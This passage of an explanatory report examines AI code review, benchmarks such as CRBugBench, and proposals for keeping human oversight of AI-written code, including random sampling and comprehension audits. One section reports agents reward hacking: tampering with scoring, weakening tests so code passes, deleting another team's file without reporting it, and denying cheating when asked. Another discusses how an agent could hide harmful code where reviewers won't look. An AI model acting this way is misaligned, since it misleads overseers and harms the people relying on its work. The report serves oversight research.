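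Participants could check the model's help much more easily on the story than on the exam questions. They asked for quotations from the story and looked them up in the text. On the exam questions, they could only ask the same thing in several ways and watch for inconsistencies, and they sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. When the group was 99% confident in its combined answer, it was right 88% of the time about the story and 81% of the time on the exam questions. Similarly, a code reviewer can easily check a report that names a line and an input that breaks it, but a report that rests on how a graphics chip behaves may not be as easy to check.

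### Critics trained on inserted bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI built on the work of Saunders and colleagues by training a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. To keep the bugs difficult, OpenAI asked them to check that an existing AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained another model to predict those ratings and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model would rate highly.

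Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. Without a known bug, they agreed less often about which critique was better, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and secondly because they had gaps in their knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries. The models therefore made up for some missing specialist knowledge as well as some missing effort.

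The models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and had fewer false or trivial complaints, though still more than the contractors wrote unaided. The contractors mainly filtered the model's comments, often deleting them but less often adding their own, which is what one would expect if confirming a reported defect is easier than finding one.

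McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The critic found real mistakes that the first rater had missed, but most of its reports did not lead to a much lower rating.

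The code in these tests was short and fitted in a single file. McAleese and colleagues didn't investigate bugs spread over many lines, let alone bugs that depend on a distant part of a large system.

### Known bugs in real projects

Tests on whole projects came later. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced CRBugBench, a set of 1,800 past pull requests that each contained a bug somebody later confirmed. Of these, 1,000 come from 98 public GitHub projects and 800 from two very large private codebases at one company.

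The researchers drew half of the public bugs from human reviewers' comments that pointed out a bug and led to a fix before the change was merged. The other half got past review. For each of those, they started from a later bug fix and used the version history to find the pull request that had last changed the same lines. Language models filtered out comments about style, new features and other things that weren't bugs. The researchers checked 40 of the resulting bugs by hand and found that 37 were real and detectable from the available material.

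An AI reviewer gets the project as it stood at the time, with all later history deleted and no internet access. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It can search and run the code, and it lists the problems it finds in order of severity. Three language models then vote on whether any of the first five matches the known bug. On a sample of 40, their verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the researchers'.

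| Known bugs in public projects | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by human reviewers before merging | 59.1% | 79.6% |
| Missed by human reviewers and fixed later | 36.4% | 64.2% |
| All | 47.7% | 71.9% |

The two models came out about five months apart, in February and July 2026. A review by Opus 5 took ten minutes and cost about three dollars. A person reading at Fagan's rate of 150 lines an hour would need an hour and a quarter to read the median change of 189 lines. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, have come out since, so the best AI reviewers are probably better now.

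The agents scored as much as 25.5 percentage points lower on the private codebases. One reason is that only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects. Finding the rest required other files, knowledge of the project or a test run. But this difference explained only about a fifth of the gap. The models may also have seen some of the public projects and their later fixes in training, whereas they can't have seen the private code.

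Several things that make review hard for people also made it hard for the agents. They were less likely to find the bug in larger changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the changed lines. Project size made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for the size of the change.

When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Across the six strongest models, agents opened that file in 96% of reviews and reported some problem in it in 80%, but identified the bug itself in only 56%. Reading speed hardly limits these agents, though it is the most obvious limit on a human reviewer. They still have to understand what they read, and they spent only 8% of their steps running the code to see what it did.

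### What a person and an agent find together

Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and Opus 5 would together find 82.1% of the bugs. This figure depends on the benchmark's design, in which human reviewers caught all of one half of the bugs and none of the other half. Opus 5 can therefore add only the bugs it finds in the second half, which are 64.2% of that half, and this gives 50% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%. The total would be lower in a project whose reviewers catch a smaller share of bugs.

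Comparing the two halves also tests whether people and AI miss the same bugs. If their errors were independent, the agent would find 71.9% of both the bugs people caught and the bugs they missed, and people and the agent together would find 86% of all the bugs. The agent does worse on the bugs people missed, so some bugs are hard for both, but the overlap is moderate. An AI reviewer that finds nearly two thirds of the known bugs that human reviewers missed could greatly improve most projects.

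The benchmark doesn't measure how much time false alarms would waste. Opus 5 typically listed six or seven problems per change, and the score depends only on whether one of the first five matched the known bug. Some of the other problems listed may have been real bugs that nobody had recorded. No human reviewer read these lists, so the 82.1% score would hold in practice only if people recognised every correct report and acted on it.

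### What people do with the help

Rosalia Tufano and colleagues tested that assumption most directly, in a controlled experiment with expert developers published in 2025. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, AI-written reviews changed where the experts looked and helped them find more low-severity problems, but did not help them find more high-severity ones, save time or make them more confident. The AI reviews presumably came from models much weaker than Opus 5, and Opus 5 found severe bugs more readily than minor ones, so the result might be different today. The experiment still suggests that an AI reviewer's benchmark score may not show how much it helps a person.

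People's judgement of code can also depend on who they think wrote it. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, analysed answers from 79 master's students and 14 professionals. Each participant chose between two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. The researchers then told them that a person had written one patch and an AI system the other, although AI had written both, and let them choose again. Participants abandoned their first choice 17% of the time when told that AI had written it and 6% of the time when told that a person had.

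The students accounted for the whole difference. The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under either label, though 14 people are too few to show that the label doesn't affect professionals. All the patches had passed tests and a manual check, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can spot a bad one. Professionals mentioned security in 27% of the explanations they gave for their first choice, and students in 49%. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken security for granted because they knew the patches had passed tests. A busy reviewer might do the same after an AI reviewer has approved a change.

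*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI explanations make code easier to understand. Twenty students read six Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines, three of them with an AI chatbot to consult. Every few seconds, a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder buzzed, and the student pressed a button in response. Slower responses indicate a busier mind. Responses were 11% slower with the chatbot, even excluding periods when participants were typing, and still 7% slower during a later quiz without it. Yet participants didn't rate the work as harder.

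The students' quiz scores were almost identical, 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without. Many scores were close to the maximum, so the quiz could easily have missed a benefit on harder code. About a quarter of participants said they let the explanations replace their own reading. The programs were short and the readers inexperienced, so the 11% is poor evidence about an expert facing a large system. Still, these students didn't notice the extra effort, which is a reason to doubt reviewers who say that AI has made reviewing easier.

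AI assistance could also affect how much people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that, in controlled experiments, people repeatedly perform better with AI assistance, but their later performance without it stays the same or gets worse. The outcome varies a lot with how people use the assistance. The paper does not treat this as proof that AI is eroding skills on a large scale, and notes that companies can measure output much more easily than learning. In code review, reduced learning could speed up the gradual loss of people who know the code.

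### Why shared errors matter

The benefit of adding AI reviewers depends on how often they miss the same defects. Suppose each reviewer misses 28% of defects. If their misses are independent, three reviewers together miss only 0.28³, or about 2%. But if every model misses the same 20% of defects and each reviewer independently finds 90% of the rest, each still misses 28%, while three together miss just over 20%. One reviewer's score is therefore not enough to predict how many defects three would miss.

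The same problem arises when AI both writes and reviews the code. A model that misreads a requirement while writing may misread it in the same way while reviewing. If it checks its work before submitting it, any remaining defects are ones it didn't recognise, and a second copy of the model is poorly suited to finding them. This arrangement is common. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) counted 208,145 pull requests in public GitHub data that the same AI product had written and reviewed, and 45,269 written by one AI product and reviewed by another. One product can run several models, so the first group includes some reviews by a different model.

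In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the public bugs alone. Having a coordinating agent merge three of its reviews into one list raised the figure only to 60.8%, and merging reviews from three different models did no better, at 59.8%. Three reviewers of this quality would have found about 92% between them if their misses were independent. Part of the shortfall may be due to the merging, because the coordinating agent could have thrown out correct reports, as Lucent's review teams may have done in their meetings.

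Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how much repeated readings overlap, without a merging step. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and Dong kept 110 that passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from a different company, then read each function eight times. One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty functions. At least one of the eight readings caught 30.0%, about half of the 60% expected if the readings had been independent. The eight readings also wrongly rejected 16% of correct functions.

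Using more kinds of model caught more faulty functions but also rejected more correct ones. Twenty readings by three model families caught 48% of the faulty functions and rejected 36% of the correct ones. With six families, 32 of the 110 faulty functions still went undetected in all forty readings.

Many of these misses may come from incomplete specifications rather than blind spots in the usual sense. The three families missed 57 functions between them, and two AI raters agreed that for 44 of those, the written specification left it unclear what the function should do. It allowed more than one behaviour, but the hidden tests accepted only one, and adding reviewers can't supply the missing requirement.

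Dong's experiment leaves open whether models are more lenient towards code from their own company. A stronger Claude model's catch rate for faulty functions was 26 percentage points lower than GPT-5.6 Terra's, but the Claude model also rejected far fewer correct functions. When Dong counted any complaint, however minor, as a catch, the Claude model caught more. The two models also ran with different randomness settings, which affect how much a model's reviews vary between runs. The experiment tested CrossAudit, apparently Dong's own system, which requires the reviewer to come from a different company, so Dong had some reason to hope for a clearer result.

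### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Shared errors are most dangerous in code that already looks right. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used system for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 turned out to be wrong under stricter tests and a manual check.

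Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three levels of effort. The best combination, Opus 5.5 at high effort, still accepted 45% of the wrong patches, compared with 67% at low effort. It wrongly rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones. Older models seem to have been much worse at recognising correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested five of them, including GPT-4o. The models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when asked to explain the verdict and propose a fix.

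Shen and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 at high effort a second time on 20 of the patches, and it never changed its verdict. A wrong patch had a 45% chance of passing one review, so it would have a 20% chance of passing two independent reviews (0.45²). If the verdict never changes, the chance stays at 45%, and the second review adds expense without catching more wrong patches. Twenty patches are too few to rule out occasional changes. The researchers later tested two more wrong patches that they had left out by mistake, and all three models approved both at every level of effort.

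One source of shared errors may be the public code that models learn from. Given only the description of a problem, without access to Django's code, Opus 5.5 reproduced 67% of the lines in the official fix that it couldn't have copied from the description. Reviews that relied on memory of the official fix accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% for other reviews. This is surprising, because remembering the right answer should help a reviewer. But the patches in the first group may have been harder, and an AI judged which reviews relied on memory.

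The 45% probably overstates how many real defects got through. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, an AI coder judged that the problem description didn't require the behaviour the stricter test checked, so the reviewers may have been right to accept some of them. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that puts every change through AI review, so they had no obvious interest in making AI reviewers look bad.

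The same text can also mislead both human and AI reviewers. In one CRBugBench task, taken from the browser-testing tool Selenium, a code comment and the author's description both said what a condition was supposed to do. The condition didn't do that, but every model approved it. A human reviewer in a hurry could easily have made the same mistake, since reading the author's explanation is usually the quickest way to understand a change.

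### Wider reach or misplaced trust?

In the earlier example, a system had four specialist parts with ten defects each, and one specialist who read everything found about 8 of the 40. To see what an AI reviewer could add, we can assume it finds 72% of the defects in every part, independently of the specialist.

| Arrangement | Defects found, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 8 |
| AI reviewer alone, with every report accepted | 29 |
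| Both, if the specialist recognises every correct report | 31 |
| Both, if the specialist recognises only half of the correct reports in unfamiliar parts | 21 |

The gain is large, but nearly all of it comes from the AI reviewer. When a specialist can't judge reports from other fields, filtering them does more harm than good, because the specialist rejects more real defects than his or her own reading adds. Accepting those reports on trust would be better, despite the false alarms. Even in the best case, about nine defects remain, seven or eight of them in the parts the specialist doesn't know. If the AI reviewer reports nothing in those parts, the specialist can't tell whether it missed a defect or there was none to find.

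AI review therefore lets an expert check more of a system, most clearly when someone can demonstrate the defects it reports. A database expert can see that an input crashes a graphics driver without understanding the driver. When the report is only an argument about how the chip behaves, the expert has to trust it or ask a graphics specialist. When the AI reports no defects, the expert always has to trust that it didn't miss any.

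An AI reviewer is likely to help an expert more with an unfamiliar specialism than with an unfamiliar system. Models are trained on the large public literature about subjects such as security and Python libraries, and OpenAI's critic models made up for some of what contractors didn't know about these subjects. Much less has been published about how one company's billing system depends on its reporting routines, and AI reviewers did worst on private code.

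None of these studies fully tests how far an AI reviewer extends a human one. CRBugBench uses realistic code but doesn't test people using the results, while the experiments with people used short programs or patches already known to be correct. A sandwiching experiment could combine realistic code with human reviewers by giving database experts an AI reviewer and a graphics driver with known defects, then having graphics specialists grade what the database experts approved.

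## Proposals for overseeing AI-written code that no one can read in full

### Code that builds the next model

The companies that develop the most capable AI systems now use those systems to write most of their own code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still have to approve that code.

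Some of this code trains and tests new AI models, so a defect in it can affect how the next model behaves. Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that such a defect is expensive to correct, because the company must retrain the model, and that nobody may be able to detect it in the finished model. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark thinks each version of Claude could eventually build the next without human involvement. Anthropic warns that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could then become more frequent and less well understood with each generation.

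Anthropic predicts that human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development" if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Later in the same article, the company says review is already a bottleneck there. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Google's developers spent 3.2 hours a week on review in 2016, and reading eight times as much code at the same speed would take nearly 26 hours a week.

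An AI reviewer now reads every proposed change at Anthropic before it can be merged. When the company tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is a useful gain, since the company's engineers had missed all of those bugs, but the AI reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them.

Google DeepMind described a more gradual change in October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A person can steer an agent without reading the code it writes, so this figure doesn't measure how much code people reviewed. In August 2026 Anthropic classed 26% of its research and development work as led by Claude, meaning that Claude did most of a task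 from a general request while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can do all of this without understanding the result. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### When the author may cheat

AI agents sometimes get a good score on a task without doing it properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent had to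 free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. A large company whose agents completed 10,000 tasks like these every week would still have about 80 cases of cheating a week at Astra's rate and 410 at the rate of the two Claude models. Everyday programming may offer fewer chances to cheat than the scenarios Gray Swan wrote to measure cheating.

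Reviewers normally assume that the author of the code is honest. They use the author's description to decide what to look at, treat passing tests as evidence even when the author also wrote the tests, and ask the author about anything that puzzles them. An agent that cheats can make all of this misleading. For example, it might weaken a test until the code passes and then describe the task as complete. Asking the agent may not help either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked.

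Most cheating of this kind is probably not meant to deceive a reviewer. The agent that deleted the file had found a quick way to free up space. But the detection rates from experiments, such as the 53% of faults that individuals found in Hatton's short program, are for accidental faults or faults that researchers had confirmed people could find. Nobody knows how far the rate would fall for code that an agent had written to look correct. Cheating on small tasks may also be an early sign of worse behavior. InternetUA's report mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

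### A person reads every change

Debian, a volunteer project that publishes a version of Linux, and OWASP, a non-profit that advises on software security, require human review of every pull request. According to Newman and colleagues, both projects cite security and the need for a person to be responsible.

If members follow it conscientiously, this policy stops a project from merging more code than they can read. A hundred reviewers who each read for four hours a day at Fagan's 150 lines an hour can approve at most 60,000 lines a day, however much code their agents write. Being responsible may also make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's advice more thoroughly.

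A project can require reviewers to approve code much more easily than it can ensure that they understand it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a person supervising an agent has to pursue their own goal while also permitting or refusing actions, judging whether the agent's choices are accurate and safe, and foreseeing the consequences. They argue that keeping a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person "can independently see into the loop".

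Requiring a person to read every change is therefore sensible for a project that is willing to merge less code. A volunteer project like Debian can accept that more easily than an AI company, which would fall behind its competitors if it went back to merging code only as fast as people can read it. Without a limit on volume, every merged change will probably have an approval, but there will be little evidence that anyone understood the code.

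### No person reads any change

StrongDM, which sells security software, includes the sentence "Code must not be reviewed by humans" in its instructions to its agents, Newman and colleagues report. The company relies on agents and tests instead of human review. OpenAI has also built software with little or no human involvement.

There is a reasonable argument for a strict ban on human code review. People miss many defects even when they read slowly, and the best AI reviewers now find most of the known bugs that human reviewers missed in public projects. Engineers who don't have to read code can spend the time on better tests and clearer specifications. A ban also prevents the false confidence that comes from a quick human approval.

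But under this policy, tests and AI reviewers decide whether code passes, so an agent that cheats will exploit them. A company can make this harder by hiding some tests from the agents that write the code, or by using AI reviewers from another developer. The tests still cover only what somebody thought to test, and different models often miss the same defects. Formal verification is much harder to cheat, but it checks only the properties in the specification. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that AI review can't replace human understanding until somebody has shown that it is adequate.

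The company also needs people who can work out the causes of failures that the tests didn't cover. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". A company may reasonably accept this risk for an internal tool whose failures are obvious and easy to reverse. The risk is harder to justify for code used to train a model or to decide whether the model is safe to release, because a failure there may not be obvious until much later.

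### People read the risky changes

Many companies will probably have people review only some changes, as Meta did when it let low-risk changes skip human review. At an AI laboratory, people could concentrate on reviewing the code that trains models, grades their answers, controls what agents are allowed to do, or monitors those agents. An expert in one of these areas would then have time to understand a change properly.

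This policy depends on knowing which changes are risky before anyone has read them. A change that looks routine, such as widening an advertising ID, can still break distant code. The problem is worse if the author is dishonest, because an agent that can tell which changes people will read can put harmful code in the others. A risk score that works well on accidental faults may then fail completely, because it was trained on changes by authors who weren't trying to evade it.

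### What a random sample can find

An agent can't avoid a random sample in this way, as long as the expert chooses the sample after the code is finished. Suppose agents write 1,000 changes, 10 of them dangerous, and an expert reads a random 5% of the changes and recognises 53% of the dangerous ones in that sample. The chance that the expert reads and recognises any given dangerous change is 0.05 × 0.53 = 2.65%. The chance of missing all ten is (1 − 0.0265)¹⁰, or about 76%, so the expert has only a 24% chance of catching at least one.

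Catching one dangerous change can matter a great deal, because the company then knows to search for others like it. The table compares reading changes at random with reading those that a risk score ranks highest. It assumes that six of the ten dangerous changes are among the 100 ranked highest, which is the success rate in the example Adams and colleagues gave for Meta's risk model.

| Changes the expert reads | Number read | Dangerous changes caught, on average | Chance of catching at least one |
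|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 50 | 0.3 | 24% |
| Random 10% | 100 | 0.5 | 42% |
| Riskiest 10%, if they include six of the ten | 100 | 3.2 | 99% |
| Riskiest 10%, if the author has avoided them | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 5.3 | More than 99% |

A good risk score makes the expert's time about six times as productive, but only while the dangerous changes are among those it rates as risky. It therefore makes sense to spend most of the time on those changes and the rest on a random sample of the others. Even an expert who reads everything misses nearly five of the ten dangerous changes on average, and has less than a one in 500 chance of catching them all.

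Random sampling is much better at measuring common problems. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 changes lack an adequate test, which an expert can recognise reliably. A random 50 will contain about ten of them, and the expert can estimate that between 9% and 31% of all changes have the problem. Reading 400 changes from a much larger collection would narrow that range to between 16% and 24%. The precision depends almost entirely on how many changes the expert reads, so a company with a million changes needs about the same size of sample as one with 10,000.

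Finding no dangerous changes in a random sample is weak evidence that there are none in the program. If 110 of the 1,000 changes were dangerous, an expert who catches 53% of the dangerous changes they read would still have about a 5% chance of reading 50 at random and finding none. An expert who finds none can therefore be fairly confident only that fewer than 11% of the changes are dangerous, and in a program that trains an AI model, even one could be too many.

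### How much a supervisor has to understand

Reading policies measure what people looked at. Another approach is to ask what they understand. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum that a person in a particular role has to understand for their supervision of an AI system to mean anything. The person must be able to do three things:

- check the system's output, beyond whether it looks plausible;
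- reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure;
- recognise when to stop and get help.

Being good at one part of oversight doesn't make up for being unable to do another. An engineer might notice that a program gives the wrong answer but not know which assumption failed or how to fix the program. People below the threshold can still approve changes, but Lin and colleagues call this "empty oversight".

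To meet the threshold, programmers need to know what the code assumes, how it can fail and why its designers chose that structure. They don't need to remember syntax or be able to write the code by hand. Lin and colleagues suggest testing programmers without AI help, for example by asking them to diagnose a planted bug or explain what caused a past incident.

They also argue that more accurate AI doesn't remove the problem, because people get less practice at correcting it and may not notice that they have lost the ability. This is plausible and has some support from experiments on AI and learning. Lin and colleagues argue that supervision often collapses suddenly instead of declining gradually, because tests and routine work hide the loss of understanding until something unusual happens. There is less evidence for such a threshold, and they don't measure where the collapse occurs, so a company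 would have to choose its own passing mark.

### An examination that can stop a release

Bodkin and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure with consequences, which they call a comprehension audit. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the way a model is trained. It may span hundreds of commits across many pull requests, or hundreds of simultaneous agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted the results must then explain it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, arranged at short notice. They can use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or answer questions.

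The standard has three tiers. The team needs a deep understanding of the design, how the code behaves, and the process that produced it. The team also needs to be familiar with the main findings and the analysis behind them. It doesn't have to explain why the AI model behaves as it does, since nobody can fully do that yet. For each important question, at least one member of the team has to give an adequate answer.

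Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case. A team has built a program, about 70% of it written by agents, that tries different ways of training a model and automatically passes the best version to other teams. Every pull request was reviewed and all the tests passed. The team's leader explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens when a training run stops early, and the leader answers that the program leaves the run out of the ranking. A colleague looks at the code and finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore be ranked first. Nobody at the meeting knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

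A failure would halt any release that depends on the work, including use inside the company, until the team had corrected the problem and shown the auditors that it understood the work. A smaller gap could lead to a conditional pass with a deadline. A department that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. The team could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in place while the board decided. Individuals are not supposed to be punished, partly so that they have less reason to bluff.

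Like random reading, the audits are best at finding common problems. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same 99% chance takes 90 audits, and by the same formula 1% would take 459. Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial with about two audits a week. At that pace, 459 audits would take more than four years, so the auditors would also have to use warning signs to choose what to examine.

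The most serious objection is that people can understand a piece of work and still be wrong about it. In a second invented case, an engineer reruns a test after a strange result, gets a normal one and reports only the normal one. The engineer can't justify leaving out the first result, and the audit report recommends more rigorous analysis. The team still passes, because it understands what it did. Bodkin and colleagues deliberately separate understanding from correctness so that the audit clearly tests understanding. But a pass is therefore not evidence that the code is safe, because a team might give an excellent account of a program in which an agent has hidden one harmful line.

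It's also unclear whether the audits would work as intended, since nobody has tried them at a leading laboratory. Engineers could cram beforehand, although the short notice and follow-up questions should make this harder. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may hesitate to fail it, and there are only a few such companies to work for. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a trial might find no gaps either because the staff understood their work or because the audits were bad at finding gaps. The workload, at least, looks manageable. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting training the auditors and giving them access.

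### Fewer comments per line

To look for signs that people are paying less attention, Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. For changes that had a human review, they counted the comments people made on particular lines of code.

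In early 2024, people made about 4.0 comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, they made 1.8 on changes with no sign of AI use and 1.4 on changes with such signs. The rate fell almost as much for changes with no sign of AI use, perhaps because many uses of AI leave no trace.

The total number of people's review comments roughly doubled between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while the number of reviewed lines more than quadrupled. The comment totals come from multiplying the monthly comment rates by the amount of reviewed code, leaving out accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in any one quarter. Human attention seems to have grown, but not nearly enough to keep up with the code. The line counts include machine-generated files, which need few comments, so the loss of attention to important code may be smaller than these figures suggest.

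For the accounts that merged the most changes, the share of changes reviewed by a human fell from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. The share was still 44% among projects that were active throughout the study, so a change in which projects were in the data caused much of the fall. Bodkin and colleagues didn't check whether these accounts used AI.

They suggest that auditors treat a fall in comments as a reason to look more closely at a project, but not as proof that people have stopped understanding the code. A steady rate of comments would not be reassuring by itself either. In their invented case, the team that failed had reviewed every change, and its review times were normal.

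### Who answers for the code

Bodkin and colleagues require only that somebody on the team understands each important aspect of an AI training system. No single engineer can explain a whole system, so requiring one person to understand everything would stop all work on it. Their proposal fits the way large projects already divide code among specialists, but it doesn't ensure that anyone understands how the parts interact. For example, one engineer may know how training runs end and another how the ranking program works, while neither knows what the ranking program does with a run that ended early. Auditors have to ask about such interactions directly, and should fail the team if nobody can answer.

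Teams also lose understanding when people leave. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues would give a team about two months after an expert leaves to recover the lost knowledge, if it wants to keep building on that person's work.

Even a team that knows its code well may not be able to check everything it has to approve. An engineer who has to approve 40 changes in four hours has six minutes for each. After AI use became common at He and colleagues' company, the median pull request was 61 lines, which takes 24 minutes to read at Fagan's rate. If a dangerous change gets through, the engineer's name is on the approval, but the manager who set that target made careful reading impossible.

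Lin and colleagues argue that responsibility should match a person's ability to check the work and intervene. Where a company's rules make that impossible, they would hold the people who set the rules accountable. Otherwise, the reviewer mainly protects the company by giving it somebody to blame. Bodkin and colleagues take a similar view and would make a senior executive responsible for correcting the problem after a failed audit.

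A sensible division would make engineers responsible for explaining their own parts honestly, including what they don't know, and managers responsible for making sure somebody understands every important part and connection. Executives would be responsible for how much code the company merges relative to what its people can check. None of them would need to understand the whole system to do this. But holding an executive accountable doesn't by itself help anyone understand the code. If nobody can explain how a training program chooses the next model, the company still has to simplify the program, give people time to learn it, or stop using it.
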